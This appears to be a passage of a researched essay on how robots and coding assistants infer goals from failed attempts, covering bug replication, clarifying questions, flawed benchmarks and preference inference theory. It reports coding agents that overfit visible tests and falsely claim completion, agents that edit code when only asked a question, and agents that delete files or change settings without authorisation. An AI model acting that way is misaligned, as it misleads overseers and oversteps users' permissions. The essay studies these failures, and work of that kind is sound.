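The robot should ask when it is between 20% and 90% sure of the person's goal. If a mistake wasted 50 seconds instead of 20, the robot should keep asking until it was 96% sure. A robot can therefore need more confidence to help than to guess the goal correctly.

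Waiting can also give the helper more evidence about the goal, since a second bump makes it more likely that the person wants to get into the cabinet and not on top of it. But the person loses time while the helper waits. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiments, the man didn't look at the infant for the first 10 seconds, so a robot that waited for him to look up would use up the 10 seconds it could have saved him by opening the door right away.

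## What does failing code tell an AI assistant about what the user wants?

A programming assistant, like the robot at the cabinet door, has to choose between acting and asking when a user gives it a program that doesn't work. The program is a failed attempt, since the user wrote it to do something that it doesn't do. Suppose the user has written this function in Python:

```python
def average(numbers):
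    return sum(numbers) / 3
```

The user has also supplied one test, which checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The function adds the two numbers to get 6, divides by 3 and returns 2, so the test fails. The table shows what an assistant can learn from each part of the attempt.

| Part of the attempt | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The names `average` and `numbers` | The user wants a typical value of some numbers | Whether that is the mean or the median |
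| The structure, with a list going in and one number coming out | The function should work for lists of different lengths | Whether a list can be empty |
| The approach, adding up and then dividing | The user wants the mean | What to do with missing or invalid entries |
| The error message, "expected 3, got 2" | The function divides by the wrong number | How it should behave on any other input |

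The test, the function's name and its approach are all needed to infer what the user wants. The test expects 3 for 2 and 4, but their median is also 3, so only the approach of dividing the total shows that the user wants the mean. Replacing the 3 in the function with a 2 would pass the test, but a function called `average` that accepts lists of any length shouldn't always divide by 2. Without the test, the user might have wanted a third of the total and chosen a bad name.

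Taken together, the clues suggest dividing by the length of the list, which the assistant can do in at least two ways:

```python
# Repair A
return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

# Repair B
return sum(numbers) / len(numbers) if numbers else 0
```

Both repairs pass the test. If the list is empty, repair A stops with an error because it divides by zero, while repair B returns 0. A shop might want 0 on a day when no customer leaves a rating, but a scientist would probably prefer an error to an invented measurement. The failed program doesn't show which the user wants.

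### Continue, discard or repair

An assistant can respond to the faulty function in the same three ways as someone who watches an adult drop a loop. If the user asks for a second function that measures how far each number is from the average, the assistant can repeat the bug by dividing by 3 there too, discard the attempt and write both functions from scratch, or fix the division and build on the rest.

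Early language models for code often responded to buggy code by writing more buggy code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far, than when it contained correct examples. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little.

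*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts, but that the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts grew. It attributes this to training models to predict what comes next, because buggy code in the training data is more likely than clean code to precede further bugs. Continuing the bug is therefore a good prediction, even though it does little to help the user.

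Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than incompetence, because Codex could write better code than it did. Their argument also requires that Codex can tell when a user wants correct code. They assumed that a little further training would let it recognise an instruction to write correct code, but did not test this.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, compared all three responses. They gave models a description of a programming problem and the beginning of a solution. In one set of problems, they reversed a single operator in the beginning, for example changing a plus to a minus. In the other, the beginnings came from people's failed submissions to coding contests. The table shows how often one model, CodeGen-2B, produced a program that passed every test.

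| What the model worked from | One reversed operator | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Buggy beginning, continued | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Buggy beginning, discarded | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Buggy beginning, repaired and then continued | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Buggy beginning, continued and then repaired | 23.6% | 4.7% |

The model did worse when continuing buggy code than when starting with no code. It evidently didn't use the draft as what Dinh and colleagues call a hint of the user's intent. When they examined the failures, they found that in 90% of the problems with a reversed operator, the model's usual continuations were the same after the buggy beginning as after the correct one. The model had mostly failed to react to the bug, rather than imitating bad code.

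Continuing was especially difficult in this experiment because the model could add to the draft but not change it, and the researchers had kept only drafts for which the original ending no longer worked. Repairing the draft worked much better than starting again when one operator was wrong, but not when the mistakes were real. Real drafts can contain several mistakes, as well as differences unrelated to the bug.

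Repair also lowered performance on correct beginnings from the first set, where continuing and then repairing reduced the success rate from 54.9% to 27.7%. An assistant therefore has to judge whether the user has made a mistake before deciding what the user meant.

### Do newer models still repeat bugs?

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs in Java projects and asked them to continue it. On average, each model produced 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the programmers' original mistake, and for GPT-4o, 83% were.

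However, the code the models received stopped just before the faulty line, so they could not have copied the bug from it. They may have memorised the bug, because old versions of these projects are public. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that code models tended to reproduce bugs rather than their fixes, even though their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes, and that this tendency depended heavily on which versions were in the data. A model that repeats a bug has therefore not necessarily misread the user's attempt.

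*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested whether models including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 could adapt existing code to a new program in which it no longer worked correctly. The models sometimes overlooked the bug and copied it. In up to 9.65% of cases, they fixed the bug but introduced another. For example, one model correctly replaced an undefined variable but also added code nobody had asked for, which deleted any entry whose value was zero or negative.

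### Repairing a student's program

A tutor could answer a student who wrote `sum(numbers) / 3` with a correct program that calls an averaging function from Python's library. That program would achieve the goal of the exercise but not show the student why dividing by 3 was wrong, so a tutor tries to keep as much of the attempt as possible.

Several systems use language models to repair students' programs. According to *Learner-Tailored Program Repair* (2026), PyDex looks for a similar correct program by comparing test results, while PyFiXV looks for examples that are only a few edits away. The paper criticises most such systems for concentrating on producing a correct program, when learners also want to understand what caused their bug.

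Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, measured how closely models keep to a person's attempt. They collected about 3,000 programs from seven people who had started entering online coding contests as undergraduates, and paired failed programs with the same person's later successful version. They then compared three prompts. The first asked the model to fix the program while changing as few lines as possible. The second was a stricter version of the first, developed by an automatic method that rewarded small, correct repairs. The third gave only the problem description and asked for a new solution.

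The table gives the results for GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three OpenAI models tested. They are averages over all 356 test programs, calculated here from the published group figures. A closeness score of 1 means the model's program was as similar to the failed one as the person's own fix was.

| Prompt | Correct programs | Closeness to the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new solution | 96% | 0.12 |
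| Fix with few changes | 89% | 0.90 |
| Fix under stricter instructions | 84% | 0.98 |

Seeing the person's attempt and having to preserve it made GPT-5.1 less likely to succeed, except on programs that the person had needed to change very little. On those, it succeeded 95% of the time when simply asked to fix the program, compared with 93% when asked for a new solution.

Two features of the study favour writing a new solution. The contest problems are public, so the models may have seen the answers in training, as Stoica and colleagues acknowledge. The problem descriptions also state the goal in full, so a model can ignore the attempt and still know what the program should do. But when a user supplies only the faulty `average` function, that code is the assistant's only evidence of the goal.

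The study also excluded pairs whose failed and successful programs shared less than 60% of their lines. This removed about 900 programs, more than the 567 that remained. Some of the people who wrote the excluded programs had probably realised that their plan was wrong and started again, and a tutor who preserved such a failed attempt would only preserve the mistake.

### Asking the user to approve a test

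An assistant that has found both repair A and repair B could ask the user what should happen when the list is empty. A user who hasn't noticed that the list could be empty may not think to say what should happen then, and a long written specification is tiring to check. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri et al., 2022) presents TiCoder, a method that asks the user about one concrete example at a time.

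TiCoder starts from a description of what the user wants. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs the programs on the tests and chooses a test to show the user, favouring inputs for which the candidates give different outputs. It then removes every candidate that fails a test the user accepts or passes a test the user rejects. It can repeat this with another test.

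For the `average` function, TiCoder might show the user a test in which an empty list should give 0. If the user accepts the test, repair B remains, and if the user rejects it, repair A remains. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user can also answer that the case is undefined, meaning the function should never receive an empty list. A test on 5, 6 and 7 would not distinguish the repairs because both return 6.

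Rejecting a test doesn't always reveal the goal. A user who rejects 0 as the output may want the function to return nothing, which neither repair does. A second version of TiCoder lets the user supply the correct output after rejecting a test, which in this case would show that both repairs are wrong.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a study in which 15 professional developers used TiCoder on standard programming problems. They judged the correctness of AI-generated code accurately about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported significantly less mental effort. They could also reuse the tests they approved to check later versions of the program. The results, from a small sample, show that answering questions about examples helps people check code. Because the developers began with written descriptions rather than broken programs, the study does not show how well TiCoder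 would infer the purpose of a failed attempt.

### When the tests get the goal wrong

TiCoder relies on the user to approve each test, whereas researchers who evaluate coding models usually use tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems, is built from bug reports and feature requests in public software projects. The model reads the report or request and the existing code, then writes a change, which succeeds if it passes hidden tests from the original project.

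OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of these problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, so a model could do everything the user had asked for and still fail. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, although that name wasn't in the description.

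In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests because of the other two.

OpenAI chose problems for the audit that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, and the audit includes no estimate for the other 362.

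Passing a faulty test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later release of the software rather than inferring it from the description.

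OpenAI recommended that researchers use a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the new set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also independently reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

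Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, some leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and some have descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The two reviews differed most on this last fault. It was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the public set, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Similarly, if a test of `average` used only lists of two numbers, code that always divided by 2 would pass.

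The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have solved some of the broken ones, and these make up at least a tenth of all tasks. Some of those successes may be incomplete repairs, lucky guesses or remembered solutions, so a high score is only partial evidence that a model understands what users want.

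### Do coding agents ask or guess?

Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs as well as write code, often receive requests that leave out something important. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed information from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified to test whether agents could notice the gap, ask a useful question and use the answer. Agents that could interact with a user performed up to 74% better than agents working alone. But the problems come from the same set that OpenAI audited, so some tests may have required details that no reasonable user would have mentioned.

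*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 software projects adapted from jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request and could ask questions before starting work. Another AI model, which had the full requirements, played the client. The researchers also tested two of the nine models under two other conditions, one where they couldn't ask questions and one where they had the full requirements from the start. The table shows how many of these two models' projects passed every test.

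| Agent | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, these agents regained more than half of the performance they had lost because of missing information. Even with all the requirements, they failed at least a quarter of the projects, so not every failure is a misunderstanding. GPT-6 Astra scored highest after asking questions, at 67%, but it had also helped construct the tasks and tests, which might have given it an advantage.

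The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether they would ask unprompted. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, because another AI model checked each of its answers for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. Real clients may not know what they want until they see something that doesn't work.

An agent that doesn't ask the user for clarification can try to infer the rest of the request from a few examples. *AgentSWE* (2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other AI agents. In most tasks, the coding agents could test their work on a few visible cases before it was tested on hidden cases covering the full request. None of the coding agents came close to delivering everything requested. Some fitted their programs too closely to the visible cases, and some claimed without evidence to have finished.

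Agents can also misunderstand the answers they get. Li and colleagues questioned each agent about the requirements after its conversation with the client. Of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, each agent still got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong. Agents also explained some requirements correctly but then failed to implement them, which happened for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. Similarly, an assistant could agree that an empty list should give 0 and then write repair A.

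## What goes wrong when a machine reads a goal into a failure?

A machine that copies a failed attempt will usually just fail again. A machine that infers a goal and acts on it can bring about something the person never wanted. This can happen in at least four ways:

- It sees a goal where there was an accident. For example, a user pastes the first half of an old function into a program by mistake, and an assistant writes the second half.
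- It picks the wrong goal because the right one was not among its hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had people guide a robot arm so that it kept a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had no measure of distance from a person, and it sometimes inferred that they wanted to protect a laptop.
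- It takes a deliberate stop for a failure. A user starts deleting a folder of old photographs, changes their mind and stops halfway. An assistant that treats the half-empty folder as unfinished work deletes the rest.
- It completes a goal that the person wanted to reach without help. A student who asks why the `average` function returns 2 wants it to work, but may want to fix it themselves.

Better evidence about what people want would help in the cases of the pasted code, the coffee and the photographs, but not in the student's case, where the assistant has already identified the goal. A machine can also go wrong when the right goal is among those it considers, if it misjudges what the person was able to do.

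### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

To infer a goal from a failure, an observer has to assume something about how the person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the observer can't learn this from behaviour alone. In their model, the observer sees only the person's actions, which come from a reward function that scores how much the person wants each result, and a planner that turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and slips.

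Suppose a loop must end up either on the prong or on the table, and an adult always drops it on the table. Two opposite descriptions fit:

| What the adult wants | How the adult chooses | What the adult does |
|---|---|---|
| The loop on the table | Always takes the best action | Drops the loop |
| The loop on the prong | Always takes the worst action | Drops the loop |

The two descriptions agree in every other situation too, because reversing both the wants and the choices leaves the actions unchanged. More observation can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in any situation. Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner does the same thing whatever the person wants. If an observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the observer does, some possible goal would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

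When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the wants and the planner. The program for the second row of the table is hardly longer than the program for the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Some of the shortest programs describe a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way, or one who wants to do exactly what they did at every moment. A more sensible description, such as an adult who wants the loop on the prong but has poor aim, is probably longer because it also has to specify when and how the aim fails.

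Armstrong and Mindermann offer that last step as a conjecture. They argue that views of what counts as rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time, so a judgement about someone's mistakes must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one that makes a favoured description very short.

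Their example of a poker player shows that the problem also arises with plausible descriptions. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, but she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has them. If Bob wins, Alice has failed in the first case and succeeded in the second.

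An observer can make progress only by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The models described earlier already contain several:

- People choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the adult who always takes the worst action. It is hard to see how anyone could attribute goals without it, and models that include it match adults' judgements fairly well.
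- Errors scatter around the target, as in the calculation with the three drops. This suits an unsteady hand but not a mistaken plan.
- Some goals are more common than others. This favours hanging the loop over dropping it, but may lead the observer to overlook an unusual goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A machine that works with people has good reason to adopt those assumptions, although people can also share a bias.

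### Do people see too many intentions?

People can pass their assumptions to machines through the labels they put on training data. For example, Epstein and Vondrick asked online workers "What was the goal in this video?", which presupposes that there was one.

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, argues that adults assume by default that every action is intentional. She gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts intentional. Others, who described what came to mind, tended to read the acts as intentional, even in "She broke the vase". In a third study, people who had sorted sentences as intentional or unintentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had judged how pleasant the sentences were. Rosset takes this as a sign that recognising an accident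 requires extra thought.

Later studies support the tendency to see actions as intentional better than they support Rosset's explanation for it. In *Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015), students read an average of 7.47 of Rosset's 12 most ambiguous sentences as describing intentional actions. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) replaced the sentences with a video of a finger pressing a key, to avoid the influence of wording. A mechanism under the key was pulling the finger down, but people called the movement intentional in 62.5% of trials in the laboratory and 61.1% online. Rosset's account predicts that remembering a string of digits at the same time should leave people less capacity to recognise accidents, but doing so had no significant effect on their judgements.

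The participants had heard that some movements would be intentional, and every video was the same, so the experiment shows only which judgement people favour when they can't tell whether a movement was intentional. Direct evidence also contradicts Rosset's finding about speed. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that people who had to answer quickly were no more likely to see intention, and that they judged unintentional acts faster and more consistently. How a behaviour is described also affects the judgement. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people judged concrete, low-level behaviours intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind.

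None of these experiments involved labelling data for machines, so they don't show how much the bias affects labels. It could cause two kinds of error. A worker who thinks a woman broke the vase on purpose mistakes the outcome for the goal. A robot trained on such labels would treat a dropped loop as a success. A worker who has to name a goal for someone who slipped on ice may invent one, and the robot would learn to complete actions that nobody had started. Letting workers answer "no goal" or "can't tell" would reduce the second error but not the first.

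### When none of the known goals fits

The right goal may also be missing from the machine's list. Ordinary Bayesian inference doesn't reveal this, because it divides all the probability among the goals on the list. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead estimates β, the reliability setting in the softmax formula, along with the goal. If β is low even for the best-fitting goal, the person's actions look erratic under every goal on the list, which suggests that the real one is missing.

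In an invented example, a robot's only candidate goals are a cup on the left and a cup on the right, which start out equally likely. A step towards the wanted cup has a value of 1, a step forward 0 and a step away from the cup −1. The person takes five steps forward and one to the left. If the robot fixes β at 2, that one step to the left raises the probability it assigns to the left-hand cup to 98%. If it instead starts with β equally likely to be 2 or 0, it ends up assigning a 99% probability to 0, which means that neither cup explains the steps, and the probability of each cup stays close to 50%. If all six steps had gone left, both methods would have given the left-hand cup a probability of over 99%.

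Twelve people guided the real robot's arm as it carried a cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot used three features of a movement: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from the laptop. It compared 19 ways of weighting these features at nine levels of β.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
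|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No particular goal, with low confidence |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | From some demonstrations, avoiding the laptop; from others, no particular goal |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

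The third row shows the method's main weakness. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so a wrong goal explained them well and the robot's confidence stayed high. The last row shows a different problem. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table throughout the movement, so the best possible path went straight down and then along the tabletop. People lowered the cup gradually, as they intended, but the robot interpreted this as poor execution.

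In another study, 12 people corrected the robot by pushing its arm while it moved. The robot estimated β from how directly each push caused the resulting change. If a sideways push happened to lower the cup, the robot learned little about the cup's height. When people corrected something that the robot had no measure of, this method brought its movements significantly closer to the desired ones than a method that learned from every push. People also reported less unwanted learning with this method. When the robot had the relevant measure, the two methods did not differ significantly.

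Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can arise either because the person has a goal the robot doesn't know or because the person errs in a way the robot's model doesn't allow for. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and it is especially serious for failed attempts, where the robot would expect clumsiness. Adding more goals to the list doesn't solve it, because a long enough list will usually contain some wrong goal that fits, and the robot then needs many varied demonstrations to rule that goal out. The method also assumes that the goal stays the same, and Bobu and colleagues left changes of mind to later work.

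### Assistants that answer a question by acting

Coding agents offer a way to measure unwanted completion. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real sessions with a coding agent, cut each off partway and had an AI model continue in the user's place. In one test, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow. An agent that changed the code had treated a question as an instruction. Of the three models tested, Kimi K3 did this most often, at about twice the rate of the second-highest model.

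This test comes closest to isolating a misread request, because the agent faced no other obstacle and the user had asked only for an explanation. But it doesn't show whether the agent took the question for a polite request or recognised it as a question and made the change anyway. Severe overreach was uncommon. Across this and two other tests, an AI judge gave the three models average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least overreach) to 10 (most).

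An agent can also overreach without misreading the goal. For example, it may know exactly what the user wants but delete an old backup because it is wrong about what it is allowed to delete. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied harmless requests during which an agent might also delete unrelated files or change settings. Anthropic's agent Claude Code never did such things when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but did so in 17.1% of matching scenarios without that statement. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorisation.

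### What the safeguards cost

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot has lost confidence in every goal it knows, it could stop and ask, ignore the puzzling input, or choose a movement that does reasonably well under all the goals it considers possible.

Asking takes the person's time, and it works only if the person knows the answer and the machine understands it. Even one of TiCoder's concrete test cases takes time to read and judge. A machine that asks only when its confidence is low would also miss the worst cases. The robot that inferred a wish to protect the laptop had no reason to ask, because its explanation fitted the evidence.

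Instead of inferring the goal, an agent could routinely ask. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Qu and colleagues found substantially fewer unrequested actions with OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than with more permissive agents. The products also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the result. Users who are asked constantly can also fall into the habit of approving everything without reading it.

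A machine can act on a weaker guess when its action can be undone. In the earlier example, the robot beside the cabinet needed a 90% chance of being right before opening the door without asking. If it could quickly shut the door, so that a mistake wasted 5 seconds instead of 20, 60% would be enough. But the person has to notice the mistake, and a small change in a long program is harder to spot than an open cabinet door. Some actions, such as spilling coffee or sending a message, can't be undone.

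A robot loses nothing by keeping several goals open while they all require the same action. If it doesn't know whether beads belong in the red cup or the blue one, it can pick them up and carry them towards both. Eventually it has to choose, because dropping the beads halfway achieves neither goal. Planning for every candidate goal also takes much more computation, and it doesn't help if the right goal isn't among them.

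None of this establishes when the person would rather do the job alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot designed only to serve someone's preferences would do best by taking control whenever that person acted irrationally. Their mathematics counts letting people make their own mistakes as a loss, and they acknowledge that it doesn't yet account for self-determination. Unwanted help from a robot is a milder result of the same omission.

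A machine that is too cautious about inferring goals also goes wrong, because it repeats the user's mistakes. A robot that ignores every correction it can't explain will keep tilting the coffee while its owner pushes at the arm. An assistant that treats everything in a program as deliberate will repeat the program's bugs. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who infer what people want from what they choose: failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean someone wanted to fail.

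How much an assistant should infer therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a user asks for help with `average`, the assistant can replace the 3 with the length of the list and show the change, because the evidence is good and the user can easily undo the edit. It should still ask about the empty list. With the half-deleted photographs, it should leave the rest alone until the user asks, because waiting does little harm and a deleted photograph may be impossible to recover.
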